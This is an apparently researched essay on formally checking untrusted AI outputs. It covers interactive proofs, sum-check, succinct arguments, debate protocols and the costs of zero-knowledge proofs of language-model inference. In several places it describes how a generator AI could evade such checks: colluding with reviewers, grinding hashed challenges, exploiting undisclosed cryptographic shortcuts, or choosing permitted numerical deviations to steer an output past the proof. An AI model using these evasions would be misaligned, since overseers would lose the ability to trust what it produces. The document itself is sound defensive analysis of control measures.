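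Another commenter pointed out that finding and fixing one problem after another doesn't justify concluding that the code is fine once the reports stop, because the searchers may have missed a hole or colluded with the generator. The optimistic reply was that a meaningful chance of catching each fraud is enough for delegating work to AI. That seems right when mistakes are recoverable, but not when a single undetected failure would be catastrophic.

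The same discussion contains a little evidence on how often people fail to recognise a flaw that someone shows them. The optimistic commenter asked for an example of a security hole that is hard to confirm even once pointed out. The reply was that people would mostly fail to notice such cases, so not having seen any proves little. The commenter answered that this can be tested where the truth eventually comes out, since anyone who claims to have found a hole can demonstrate it by attacking the system. The commenter had also looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could soon recognise the attacks once somebody pointed them out. Attacking the system is a sensible test, but the contest entries are written by humans and short enough to read, so they are weak evidence about code from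 a system that is much better than people at hiding things.

Wentworth's later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), shifts the dispute to specifications. He says that if he picked any object in his house, such as a refrigerator, and researched it in depth, he would usually find it worse than it should be in ways he had never thought to check. One argument in the comments is that the refrigerator problem is outside NP, because nobody can write a formula that is satisfiable exactly when a given refrigerator best serves the buyer's long-term values. The comments also discuss a contractor's C code. Formal tools exist for checking it, but stating formally what the code should do may take as much work as writing it.

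One commenter replied, fairly, that these problems are conceptual and have little to do with complexity classes. The refrigerator has no certificate because it has no specification, and more computing power would not supply that specification.

For a gate, the *for all* that worries Wentworth is already part of the definition of soundness. A sound formal checker therefore provides a guarantee that a human reviewer looking for flaws does not. His argument still counts against the gate elsewhere, because some good outputs have no certificate and some requirements have no formal statement.

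### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) uses the halting argument to show that an AI system that may answer a question or abstain cannot be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. The system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, and trusted if a group of people assume it is accurate. It reasons at human level if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving that problem too.

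The simplest version of the proof takes a deterministic system A that always finishes. Write a program G that runs A on the question of whether G halts. If A outputs "halts", G loops forever, and otherwise G stops at once. An accurate A can't output "halts", because that would make the output false. So A outputs something else, and G halts. People who trust A to be accurate can therefore conclude that G halts, but A can never output that conclusion. A more elaborate program, which takes a record of A's run as its input, extends the result to randomised systems and to systems that may run forever.

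Panigrahy and Sharan also cover all the properties in Rice's theorem, including whether a program enters a harmful state, provided that A always finishes and that running A doesn't itself bring about the property. For any time limit T, they construct a program that a deterministic A cannot classify in fewer than about T steps, though anyone who trusts A has a constant-length proof that the program doesn't halt within T. A similar conflict arises even if A's stated probabilities only have to be within 0.25 of the truth.

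The mathematics neatly restates Gödel and Turing, but the result depends heavily on its definition of "human-level". The definition requires a system to solve every problem that a person can provably solve, so a system that surpassed everyone at everything else would still fail because of one program written about itself. People would fail such a test too. Suppose someone asks Ann, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" Either "yes" or "no" would be wrong. If she stays silent, her neighbour can correctly answer "no" for her, but that hardly shows that the neighbour reasons better.

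To prove that G halts, the people in the theorem also assume that A is accurate, a premise that A itself may not have. The short proof of Gödel's sentence similarly assumes that S is consistent. If they are wrong about A, the conclusion may be false. In the simplest version they don't need the premise, because they or a second AI system could run A on G and watch it finish. Panigrahy and Sharan observe that adding the missing answer to A produces a new system, with a new program that causes the same problem. They don't claim that people are better reasoners overall, and they acknowledge that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

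If the system A is the checker together with whatever searches for its certificates, the theorem describes a harmless program that A will not approve. None of this makes a gate accept something false.

### Asking for outputs that are easy to certify

A gate's designer can respond to most of these limits by refusing anything that is hard to check. A commenter on Wentworth's halting example noted that someone who wants a program that halts can ask for one that obviously halts and reject the rest. Necula and Lee's packet filters could branch only forwards, so they always terminated. Another commenter mentioned websites that accept Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, instead of HTML, because harmful HTML is hard to recognise. A formal gate following this approach accepts an output only if it comes with a proof in a chosen system, below a chosen length. Many harmless programs may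 have no short proof that they never do harm, but the generator only has to find one useful program that has such a proof.

This is safe only if "obviously" refers to a formal check. A program that merely looks simple to a reviewer may contain a trick, and Rice's theorem has no bearing on how often a person would miss it.

Restricting programs to a form that a checker can recognise excludes some good ones. Suppose a programming language admits only programs that halt, and a checker can recognise them. Its programs that take and return a number can be listed as P1, P2, P3 and so on. A general program that takes n, runs Pn on n and adds 1 always halts, but no program in the language computes the same function, because the result differs from that of each Pn on input n. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that even some functions the language can compute require much longer programs in it. For any computable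 function f, some of these functions have a general program of length ℓ but no program in the restricted language shorter than f(ℓ). These are extreme cases, and ordinary software may lose little, but the loss depends on the task and no theorem here gives a figure.

Restriction also works only when the generator can choose which program to produce. A company that needs a new packet filter can require one that is easy to prove safe. But if it wants to know whether the filter already running on its machines is safe, the generator can't replace that filter with one that is easier to certify.

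## Theory: interactive proofs and succinct arguments

A checker that can ask random questions can confirm some claims that have no known short certificate. Carlson (2021), in *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, gives a textbook example. Someone tells a red-green colour-blind woman that one of her two wallets is red and the other green. She repeatedly hides them behind her back, swaps them or not at random, then shows them and asks which is red. If the wallets are the same colour, every answer after the first is a guess, and the chance that twenty more guesses all pick the same wallet as the first is about one in a million. She can therefore become confident that the colours differ without being able to see the difference.

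Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff developed this kind of questioning into a general theory in 1985. In an interactive proof, a checker with random numbers and polynomial time exchanges messages with a prover, which plays the generator's part. MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), a set of lecture notes, gives two conditions:

- if the claim is true, the honest prover makes the checker accept with probability at least 2/3;
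- if the claim is false, no prover of any power makes the checker accept with probability above 1/3.

The 1/3 is the soundness error. Repeating the conversation and taking the majority result makes both kinds of error as small as the designer likes. The probability comes only from the checker's random numbers, so the guarantee covers every false claim and every strategy for defending it.

### The sum-check protocol

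Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised a protocol around 1990 for checking very long sums. The prover claims a value for the sum of a polynomial g over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. With m variables the sum has 2^m terms, but the checker evaluates g only once.

Let g(x, y) = xy + x over the field of 101 elements, where arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 101. When x and y are each 0 or 1, g takes the values 0, 0, 1 and 2, which sum to 3. An honest run goes as follows.

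1. The prover claims 3 and sends p(x) = g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = 3x. The checker confirms that p has degree at most 1 and that p(0) + p(1) = 0 + 3 = 3. It picks a random challenge, 5, and computes p(5) = 15.
2. The prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 15. It sends q(y) = g(5, y) = 5y + 5. The checker confirms that q(0) + q(1) = 5 + 10 = 15, picks the challenge 7 and computes q(7) = 40.
3. The checker works out g(5, 7) = 35 + 5 = 40 for itself and accepts.

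Suppose the prover claims 4 instead. The checker would reject 3x immediately, so the prover needs another line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, such as 4x. At the challenge 5, this line gives 20, but the true line gives 15. The prover must then defend 20 and might send 10y + 5, whose values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 15. At the challenge 7, that line gives 75, but the checker computes 40 and rejects the claim.

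Two different lines meet at most once, and the prover escapes detection only if a challenge lands on the meeting point. The prover can choose almost any meeting point, but must do so before it sees the challenge. Its chance of escaping in at least one of the two rounds is therefore at most 1 − (100/101)², or 1.97 per cent, so the checker catches it about 98 per cent of the time.

The challenges have to be unpredictable. A prover that knew the first one would be 5 could send 59x + 23. Its values at 0 and 1 are 23 and 82, which add up to 105, or 4 in this field. Its value at 5 is 318, or 15 in this field, which is the true value. The prover could then answer honestly from then on, and the checker would accept the false total.

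The same argument gives the general soundness error. Let g have m variables, each with degree at most d, over a field with |F| elements. If the claim at the start of a round is false, the true polynomial would fail the addition test, so the prover must send a different one. The difference between the two is a non-zero polynomial of degree at most d, which has at most d roots. The random challenge hits a root with probability at most d/|F|, and otherwise the next round also starts from a false claim. Over m rounds,

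soundness error ≤ md/|F|.

In the example, the bound is 2/101, or 1.98 per cent. When the degrees differ, Katz's *ZK Proofs* replaces md with the sum of the degrees.

### Proving that no solution exists

Sum-check can confirm that a logical formula has no satisfying assignment, a kind of coNP claim that probably lacks short certificates. The formula becomes a polynomial when true is written as 1, false as 0, "not a" as 1 − a, "a or b or c" as 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c), and "and" as multiplication. This polynomial equals 1 on satisfying assignments and 0 on all others, so summing it over all assignments counts the satisfying ones. The formula is unsatisfiable exactly when the sum is 0.

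For a formula with 100 variables and 400 three-entry brackets, the field must have more than 2^100 elements, or a large count might leave remainder 0. Each bracket adds 1 to the degree of each of its three variables, so the degrees add up to at most 1,200. With a field of about 2^128 elements, the soundness error is at most 1,200/2^128, about 3.5 × 10^−36. The checker needs only 100 short rounds and one evaluation of the polynomial.

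The prover has a much harder job than the checker, because its first message is a sum over 2^99 assignments. The theorem guarantees that a prover with unlimited computing power could convince the checker, but no physical machine could compute this sum by adding up the terms.

Adi Shamir extended the method to all of PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. A program with that much memory can also work through every possible conversation between the prover and verifier, so the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE. This theorem, written IP = PSPACE, covers NP, coNP and the question of who wins from a chess position when the rules cap the game at polynomially many moves. It assumes nothing about the prover and uses no cryptography. However, according to the MIT notes, the honest prover in Shamir's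 protocol needs at least 2^(S log S) steps for a computation that uses S units of memory.

### Several provers, and proofs read in a few places

A checker can confirm still more if it questions two or more provers separately and compares their answers. László Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that a polynomial-time checker can then verify exactly the claims in NEXP, whose certificates may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. This theorem is called MIP = NEXP. The provers may have unlimited computing power and agree on a strategy beforehand, so two copies of one AI model would qualify. The guarantee fails if they can exchange messages once the questioning starts, which makes the barrier between them part of the trusted base.

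The PCP ("probabilistically checkable proofs") theorem shows that a prover can rewrite any NP certificate so that a checker who reads three bits at random positions has a real chance of noticing a false claim, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). The checker repeats the test until the remaining error is small enough.

Checking a few random lines of a long ordinary proof will almost always miss a single error. The rewritten certificate avoids this problem by encoding the proof in polynomials of low degree. Two different polynomials of this kind disagree almost everywhere, which is also the fact behind sum-check, so the encoding spreads any error over a large share of the text. The prover has to fix the entire text, which is longer than the original certificate, before the checker chooses where to look. The theorem doesn't supply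 certificates for claims outside NP.

### Delegating a computation

Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum found in 2008 how to make the prover's job practical for a large class of ordinary computations. Suppose a company runs a program on an untrusted machine and wants to check the output without running the program again. The protocol treats the computation as a circuit made of layers of simple operations. The values in each layer are sums over values in the layer below, so sum-check can turn a claim about one layer into a claim about the layer below it. The last claim is about the input, and the checker verifies that claim itself.

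For a circuit with S operations in D layers and an input of length n, the prover's time is polynomial in S. The checker's time is proportional to n, plus D times a power of log S. The circuit must also be regular enough for a small program to describe it, since the checker would otherwise have to read all of it. How much work the checker saves depends on the circuit's depth. Checking a billion operations takes little work if they are arranged in 100 layers, but as much work as running the original program if each operation depends on the one before.

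Soundness still holds however powerful the prover is. But the proof establishes only that a given program produces a given output from a given input. If the program is a neural network, the proof shows that the network produced the text, which may still be false or dangerous.

### Succinct arguments

Sending a whole PCP would cancel the benefit of reading only a few bits of it. In *Modern Verifiable Computation*, Thaler credits Joe Kilian (1992) with solving this problem using a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint.

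1. The prover writes out the PCP, splits it into blocks and hashes each block. It then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and the results in pairs, until a single 32-byte fingerprint is left. It sends that one to the checker as a commitment.
2. The checker picks random positions.
3. The prover sends the blocks at those positions, with the neighbouring fingerprints that link each block to the commitment. For a PCP of 2^30 blocks (about a billion), each position needs 30 fingerprints, or 960 bytes.
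4. The checker recomputes the final fingerprint, compares it with the commitment and applies the PCP test.

After step 1 the prover can't adapt the text to the checker's questions unless it knows two different texts with the same fingerprint.

Micali then removed the need for interaction, using an idea that Amos Fiat and Shamir had published in 1986. The prover computes the challenges itself by hashing its messages so far. Anyone can repeat the hashing, so one short file convinces every later reader. The record of an interactive proof can't convince them, because anyone who knows the challenges in advance can forge one, as the line 59x + 23 shows.

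Succinct arguments would suit a gate whose certificates are too long for a small checker to read. An untrusted machine could run a large trusted checker on a terabyte-long proof and produce a short argument that the large checker accepted it. The small checker would then verify only the short argument. The trusted base would include both the small checker and the definition of the large one.

Without a live checker, however, the prover can try again in private. In the field of 101 elements, 100 lines meet the true line 3x and have values at 0 and 1 that add up to the false total, 4. A cheating prover can hash these lines one after another until a line's challenge falls where that line meets the true one. If the hash function behaves like a source of random numbers, at least one line works with probability 63 per cent. If none does, the prover can try 100 second-round lines for each first-round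 line, and is then almost certain to get the false total accepted, compared with a chance of at most 2 per cent against a live checker.

A larger field solves this particular problem. With a soundness error of 1,200/2^128 per attempt, the probability that even one of 2^80 attempts succeeds is at most about 4 in a trillion.

### What a bounded prover means when the prover is an AI

Succinct arguments don't meet the definition of soundness given at the start. A hash function maps unlimited data onto a limited number of fingerprints, so some different texts must share a fingerprint. False claims can therefore have certificates that the checker would accept, but finding one should take too much computation.

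Computing power alone probably won't break a 256-bit hash function. Finding two texts with the same hash by trial and error takes about 2^128 hashes, which would take a billion machines, each computing a trillion hashes per second, roughly 11 billion years. A mathematical shortcut is a more serious concern, because nobody has proved that these hash functions have none. Such a proof would also settle P versus NP. Confidence in them rests largely on decades of failed attacks by human cryptographers, which is weaker evidence that a system much better at mathematics would fail too. A generator could also find a shortcut without disclosing it.

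Hashing the challenges also requires assuming that the hash function is as good as real random numbers. Goldwasser and Kalai showed in 2003 that this assumption can fail for every possible hash function, by constructing protocols that are sound with random challenges but unsound with hashed ones. Their examples were artificial, but researchers have since found attacks on protocols closer to practical use.

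A gate's designer can often avoid both assumptions. The generator is available when it submits an output, so the checker can send it fresh random challenges. With this interaction, the delegation protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum needs no cryptography and would remain sound even if P = NP. However, the checker has to read the whole input and exchange more messages, and other users have to repeat the exchange or trust the original checker. When the generator may be better at cryptography than any person, interaction seems worth these drawbacks if the computation has few enough layers.

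### Debate

All these protocols need the claim in formal terms, but many questions people want to ask an AI depend on human judgement, such as whether a contract is fair. Sum-check makes the checker evaluate g(5, 7), although the variables in the original formula can only be 0 or 1. A person can judge an actual contract but cannot judge one with a variable set to 5. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem are false for computations that consult a black box.

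Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed adding a second AI system that argues against the first, with a human as judge. The debaters play a zero-sum game, in which one wins exactly when the other loses. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes. There are six primes below 16, but suppose one debater, Alice, claims seven. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and answers four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The other debater, Bob, knows that the upper half contains only 11 and 13, so he challenges it. Alice splits that half again and claims two primes from 12 to 15. Bob challenges this, and she claims one prime among 14 and 15. When he challenges that too, she has to name the prime. The judge tests only the number she names and finds that it isn't prime.

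"AI safety via debate" proves that for any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge can reach the right answer through a debate of polynomially many steps, provided both debaters play perfectly. With a single debater who only supplies a certificate, a polynomial-time judge can handle only problems in NP. Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only", and the theorem limits human effort only through the judge's polynomial running time.

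The judge in a debate also depends on Bob. In an interactive proof, the verifier catches a lying prover without anyone else's help, but a false claim can survive a debate if Bob fails to find the flaw or has a reason not to mention it. The trusted base therefore includes Bob's ability to find flaws and his motive to point them out.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little the judge has to read. One debater writes down the output of every operation in a circuit, the other points to an output that doesn't follow from its operation's inputs, and the judge checks that operation. For a circuit of s operations, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million operations. For any problem that debate can decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input.

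Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an input of a million bits, for which they say around 20 queries are enough however complex the problem. But around 20 is the minimum for any answer that depends on the whole input, and their bound is 43 if checking the debate takes a circuit of a trillion operations. This difference hardly matters in practice, but it does matter that the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and bits that come from a formal transcript. The researchers leave debaters with limited computing power and questions about human values as open problems.

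### Debates with limited debaters and human judgement

The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate considers a computation of T steps, some of which require a human's answer to a question. One debater, Alice, writes out all the steps. The other, Bob, points to one he disputes, and the judge examines only that step. An honest debater needs about T log T steps of work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and the number of human answers needed doesn't grow with T. The proof allows "cross-examination", which means questioning separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other.

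The theorem requires a written argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. The debaters must also predict human answers accurately, and the human answers must be correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that how to handle judges who are wrong about some questions is an open problem.

They do allow human answers to vary at random. In their example, Alice reviews the published studies for a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. She excludes one study and estimates that three-quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes the estimate, raters examine that study alone, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

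The number of human answers in this version is proportional to K², where K measures how sensitive the conclusion is to those answers. If the probabilities of the human answers shift by ε, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most about Kε. The protocol as printed requires 192 × (150K)² × log 100 answers to the disputed question, which is about 20 million even for K = 1. A tighter analysis might reduce this figure a great deal, but "a constant number of human judgements" is not necessarily a practical number. K can also grow in proportion to T, and then the saving disappears.

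Both debate proposals use human judges mainly for training. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proposal, no human takes part when the trained system answers a real question. The user trusts Alice's output unless Bob objects, so if the protocol were used as a gate, the checker would be Bob, another AI system.

### Prover-estimator debate

Bob may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. For example, he can quickly test a 600-digit product of two large secret primes and learn that it is not prime. Alice can still argue that it is prime by splitting the possible factors into ranges and asserting that no range contains a factor. To identify the false assertion, Bob has to find a factor, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has appeared in experiments with human debaters.

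*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which Bob no longer has to locate the flaw. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose estimate she thinks is too high or too low, says which, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. Her reward depends on the size of Bob's error and on whether she got its direction right. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob can give each a probability of 0.9. Whichever one Alice picks, his estimate is probably off by only 0.1, so she gains little. A person gives one judgement per debate, in the last round.

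The main theorem compares Alice's payoffs when she is honest and when she is not. It requires that Alice can answer every subclaim and that the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if giving each subclaim at most a probability ε of having the wrong answer changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. With d levels of subclaims:

- an honest Alice with a stable argument can expect at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions, whatever Bob does;
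- against any strategy that is right on a fraction c of questions, some Bob can hold Alice's average payoff to c/ρ^(d+1) + η, where η is as small as the designer chooses.

The limit on a dishonest Alice holds even for unstable arguments. But an honest Alice may lose when the argument is unstable, so the protocol can reject correct answers.

Stability is a reasonable assumption for conclusions that rest on many independent pieces of evidence. If two-thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most of them do is stable with ρ = 4. A proof in which all ten steps are essential has ρ = 10, because one wrong step invalidates it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use debate for the less exact ones.

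The number of debates needed for training and the amount of work Bob must do both grow quickly. For ρ = 4 and d = 5, training needs on the order of a thousand debates, each with one human judgement, before it gets a useful signal. Bob's work relative to Alice's includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. For ten subclaims this factor is about 10 billion, so each claim must split into only a few parts.

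The guarantee is also an average over questions, so Alice can be wrong on a particular question and still win. This makes the theorem more useful for training a system than for deciding whether to release one output. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong, and Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are now co-authors, found and repaired the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras had used Lean to verify a version of their 2023 theorem on varying human answers, which guards against this kind of mistake.

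### Carlson's proposal

Carlson wants people to use interactive proofs to establish that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) is safe. Each generation of AGI would then check its more powerful successor the same way. Interactive proofs suit this task because they stay sound however much more powerful the prover is than the checker. Carlson's approach requires a property to prove (such as alignment with human values), a formal representation of it, a proof method that fits the representation, and suitable random numbers.

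The most detailed representation assigns a prime number to each axiom and rule in the program that controls the AGI's behaviour. Each behaviour is represented by the product of the primes that lead to it. In a small robot example, 31 stands for the test "Is task ethical?", and the route to that test is encoded as 2 × 3 × 3 × 31 = 558. Dividing 558 by 31 confirms that the route includes the test, but doesn't show what the test examines or whether it gives the right answer. The checker can do the division itself, so it gains nothing from a powerful prover. Carlson also equates permitted behaviours with composite numbers, but 2,491 (47 × 53) is composite and isn't divisible by any of the example's fourteen primes.

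At least one of the protocols is unsound as written. To compare two control programs, the checker picks random numbers, the prover evaluates a polynomial for each program, and the checker accepts if the values match. A dishonest prover can report matching values. Sum-check avoids this because the checker does the final evaluation itself.

Other protocols test randomly chosen behaviours, and Carlson suggests that the chance of error can fall to 2^−100. Repeating a test can make the verdict on one behaviour that reliable, but it cannot detect a dangerous behaviour that the sample misses.

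Carlson acknowledges that people currently cannot describe ethical axioms precisely in general, and that testing without such a description may reduce the risk but does not prove safety. Interactive proofs might still help with a narrower property, such as whether the robot's program always keeps a set distance from people in a given simulation. Someone would first have to define the distance, the simulation and "always" in terms the checker can evaluate.

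## Measurements: what it costs to prove that a computation was done correctly

Succinct arguments let a small checker confirm a long computation in seconds, but producing the proof takes far more work than the computation itself. Researchers have measured this extra work for zero-knowledge virtual machines (zkVMs), which prove that an ordinary program ran correctly, and for more specialised systems that do the same for neural networks. "Zero-knowledge" means that the proof can keep some of the data secret, such as a company's model weights, but a gate needs only the proof that the computation was correct.

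### Ordinary programs

A zkVM imitates a simple processor. A developer writes a program, usually in Rust, and compiles it to the zkVM's instructions. As *Unaligned Incentives* (2025) explains, the run becomes a table with one row per clock cycle and one column per register, and the prover shows that each row follows from the previous one by the processor's rules. The computation needed for a proof therefore grows with the number of cycles. An ordinary processor core runs about 3 billion cycles per second, so one second of its work would fill about 3 billion rows, and real systems need additional tables.

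Benchmarks have to stay small for this reason. *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance* (2025) reports timings for SP1 and RISC Zero, two popular zkVMs, on an RTX 4090 graphics card, with several inputs cut down to keep proving feasible. Compiler optimisations that speed up code on normal hardware did not reliably speed up proving. On RISC Zero, they shortened proving time noticeably in 302 cases and lengthened it in 241.

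How a program is run in a zkVM can affect the amount of proving work more than what the program computes. Ethereum, a blockchain, runs its programs on its own virtual machine, which a zkVM can imitate. *vApps* (2025) reports that this extra layer multiplies the cycle count by up to 832 compared with running native Rust in the zkVM. A single overhead factor for "general programs" would therefore mean little.

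### Why the prover pays so much

Proof systems built on sum-check work with additions and multiplications in a finite field, so every operation has to become a set of equations in that arithmetic. Nethermind's *Proof-of-Concept Formal Verification of SP1 zk chips* (2025) prints the equations for adding two 32-bit numbers in SP1. The circuit splits each number into four bytes. If a and b are the lowest bytes of the two inputs and c is the lowest byte of the result, one equation is

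(a + b − c)(a + b − c − 256) = 0.

If a = 200 and b = 100, the sum is 300, which doesn't fit in a byte, so c should be 44, with a carry into the next byte. The equation holds for c = 44 because the second factor is 0. But it also holds for c = 300, which makes the first factor 0, so a separate check must confirm that c is below 256. The unit that handles addition and subtraction has 18 equations, 8 table lookups and 3 conditions that link it to the rest of the proof, whereas a processor does the same job in one instruction.

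Neural networks make this translation harder because they normally use floating-point numbers, which need rounding and adjustment after each operation. Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, estimated how much longer this makes proving for Qwen2.5-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters and 48 blocks. They considered only the main matrix multiplications for a single token (a word or part of a word). Proving one block took 95 seconds with integers. In floating point it would take about 34 hours, an estimate scaled up from a sample of the columns in each matrix. At those rates, all 48 blocks would take about 76 minutes with integers and more than two months in floating point.

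Practical systems therefore quantise the model, rounding its weights and intermediate values to integers, so the proof applies to the rounded model. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, compared an integer version of the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama with the floating-point original at 334,705 positions in a text. The two chose the same next token about 85 per cent of the time. An earlier integer version produced nonsense because it kept too few bits at one point, but a proof that it had run correctly would still have been valid.

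Unlike matrix multiplication, exponentials and inverse square roots are not made of sums and products, so the prover looks up their values in a fixed table and proves that each lookup was correct. A table for 16-bit inputs has 65,536 entries, and one for 24-bit inputs has nearly 17 million. When Yoon and colleagues enlarged two tables from 16 to 24 bits in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, proving time rose from 103 to 266 seconds.

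Tables that are too coarse can ruin a model's predictions. At one step in Qwen2.5-7B, the inputs ranged from 0 to about 65,000 and the table entries were about 1 apart, so two-thirds of the inputs rounded to zero. With 16-bit tables throughout, the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose to about 1,500 times its previous value. Yoon and colleagues fixed this by using 24-bit tables only for that type of step. In *OpenLLM*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) also name non-linear operations and real-valued arithmetic as the main burdens.

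The prover must also commit to the weights and intermediate values, which takes a lot of memory. Lim and Yong's system represents each weight, normally two bytes, as a 32-byte field element, so a 70-billion-parameter model grows from 140 gigabytes to 2.24 terabytes. Committing to TinyLlama's weights took 353 seconds, though a service has to do that only once per model.

Splitting the proof reduces the memory needed at any one time. *zkComposer* (2026) describes how to cut a model into parts that share committed values at their boundaries. The parts can be proved one after another to save memory or in parallel to save time. *NanoZK* (2026) reports about 3.6 kilobytes of proof for each part of a network. An older tool that proves everything at once ran out of memory on the same 64-gigabyte machine. *NanoZK*'s figure of about 14 minutes for GPT-2 is a projection from smaller runs.

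### Measured costs for language models

The most commonly cited system is zkLLM, which Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang published in 2024. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM takes 388 seconds to produce a proof for Llama-2-7B and 2.4 seconds to check it, with a proof of only 183 kilobytes, and describes this as covering the whole inference. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues disagree in *DeepProve* (2026), writing that zkLLM handles only particular components, such as the softmax function that turns scores into probabilities. If they are right, 388 seconds is not the time needed to prove a complete answer.

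Newer systems prove more of the computation. *ZKTorch* (2025) reports proving GPT-2's computation in 599 seconds, against 3,601 for an earlier general-purpose system on the same hardware. DeepProve covers every token of an answer, at about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) also covers the results of external tools that the model calls. It proved one run of a coding assistant in 100 seconds and checked the proof in 0.28 seconds.

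The table compares these systems with Lim and Yong's. Its first row comes from *DeepProve*, the public code repository of Lagrange Labs, the company behind much of that work.

| Source | Model and length | Share proved | Run without proof | Proving | Checking | Proof size | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrange Labs | GPT-2, 512 tokens | all | – | 7.6 min | 1.3 s | 10.7 MiB | 24 cores, 504 GB |
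| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2, 512 tokens | all | – | 3.4 min | 0.42 s | – | – |
| Lim and Yong | TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), up to 8 tokens | all | 88 s | 20.9 min | 17.7 s | 26 MiB | 128 cores, 1 TB |
| Lim and Yong | Llama-2-70B, up to 8 tokens | 5 of 163 parts | 13.5 h | 21 min | 46 s | 4.3 MiB | 2 TB |

The gap between the two GPT-2 rows may be weak evidence about the methods. At the rate in the DeepProve paper, 512 tokens would take 2.9 minutes, less than half the time listed in the repository.

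For TinyLlama, proving took 14 times as long as running the integer model without a proof. This ratio understates the overhead because the integer model was itself extremely slow, taking 88 seconds for eight tokens. A graphics card would run the original model in less than a second, and proving took more than 1,000 times as long as that.

The 70-billion-parameter run is impressive engineering, but it does not prove that the model's answer was computed correctly. Lim and Yong proved only the first and last parts of the computation and three of the other 161, chosen at random. If one of those 161 parts were false, the check would have a 1.9 per cent chance of catching it. "Towards Verifiable AI" proposes a different shortcut, in which the prover reveals only the values along a path through the network. Checking takes 12 milliseconds but leaves most of the computation unexamined. Sampling of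 either kind may deter a company that faces many audits and a large fine from quietly serving a cheaper model, but it offers little protection against a single deliberate change.

Yoon and colleagues write that memory limits still prevent full proofs for the largest models in their study, which have 14 and 30 billion parameters. A vendor has since claimed to prove the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that the vendor published neither the proving time nor the memory needed. Commercial interests are common in this field. Lim and Yong's employer, for example, intends to deploy their protocol.

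### The price of one answer

An overhead factor is the time needed to prove a computation divided by the time needed to run it. At Gailly and colleagues' rate of 174 tokens a minute, proving a 500-token answer from GPT-2 takes 172 seconds. If the same machine could write the answer in 5 seconds without a proof, the overhead factor would be about 34. If the machine rented for $6 an hour, the answer would cost 0.8 cents and the proof would cost 29 cents.

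A model with 70 billion parameters is about 560 times larger than GPT-2. If proving time grew in proportion, proving an equally long answer would take 27 hours and cost about $160, assuming the machine had enough memory. Proving would still take 34 times as long as writing the answer, because the same machine would need 47 minutes to write it. But a commercial service with faster hardware might write it in ten seconds, and the 27-hour proof would take nearly 10,000 times as long as that.

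This extrapolation could be badly wrong in either direction. In one of Lim and Yong's tests on TinyLlama, doubling the maximum length from 8 to 16 tokens raised proving time only from 94.8 to 99 seconds, because most of the work depends on the weights. They also combined twelve short requests in one partial proof, which took 182 seconds, compared with 99 for a single request. A busy service could batch requests this way to reduce the proving time per request. Even without such savings, $160 and a day's delay might be acceptable for an occasional high-stakes output, but they would be unworkable for a chat service.

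### What the proof certifies

A proof of inference shows that specific weights, applied to a specific input under specific rules, produce a given output, not that the output is true or safe. Lim and Yong note that a commitment identifies weights, "not a marketing name", so someone trustworthy has to record which weights belong to which model. Their equations also allow small errors in some steps, and they have not shown that every permitted error leaves the output unchanged. They cite a construction by Or Zamir in which small deviations, layer by layer, control a network's final result. A generator could search for deviations that produce a chosen answer, and the proof would still pass.

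These proofs have uses in AI governance. A company could show a regulator that its public service runs the same model that outside evaluators tested. If people had good reason to trust a neural network as a checker, a proof could show that it had approved an output. In both cases the assurance comes from earlier evidence about the model.

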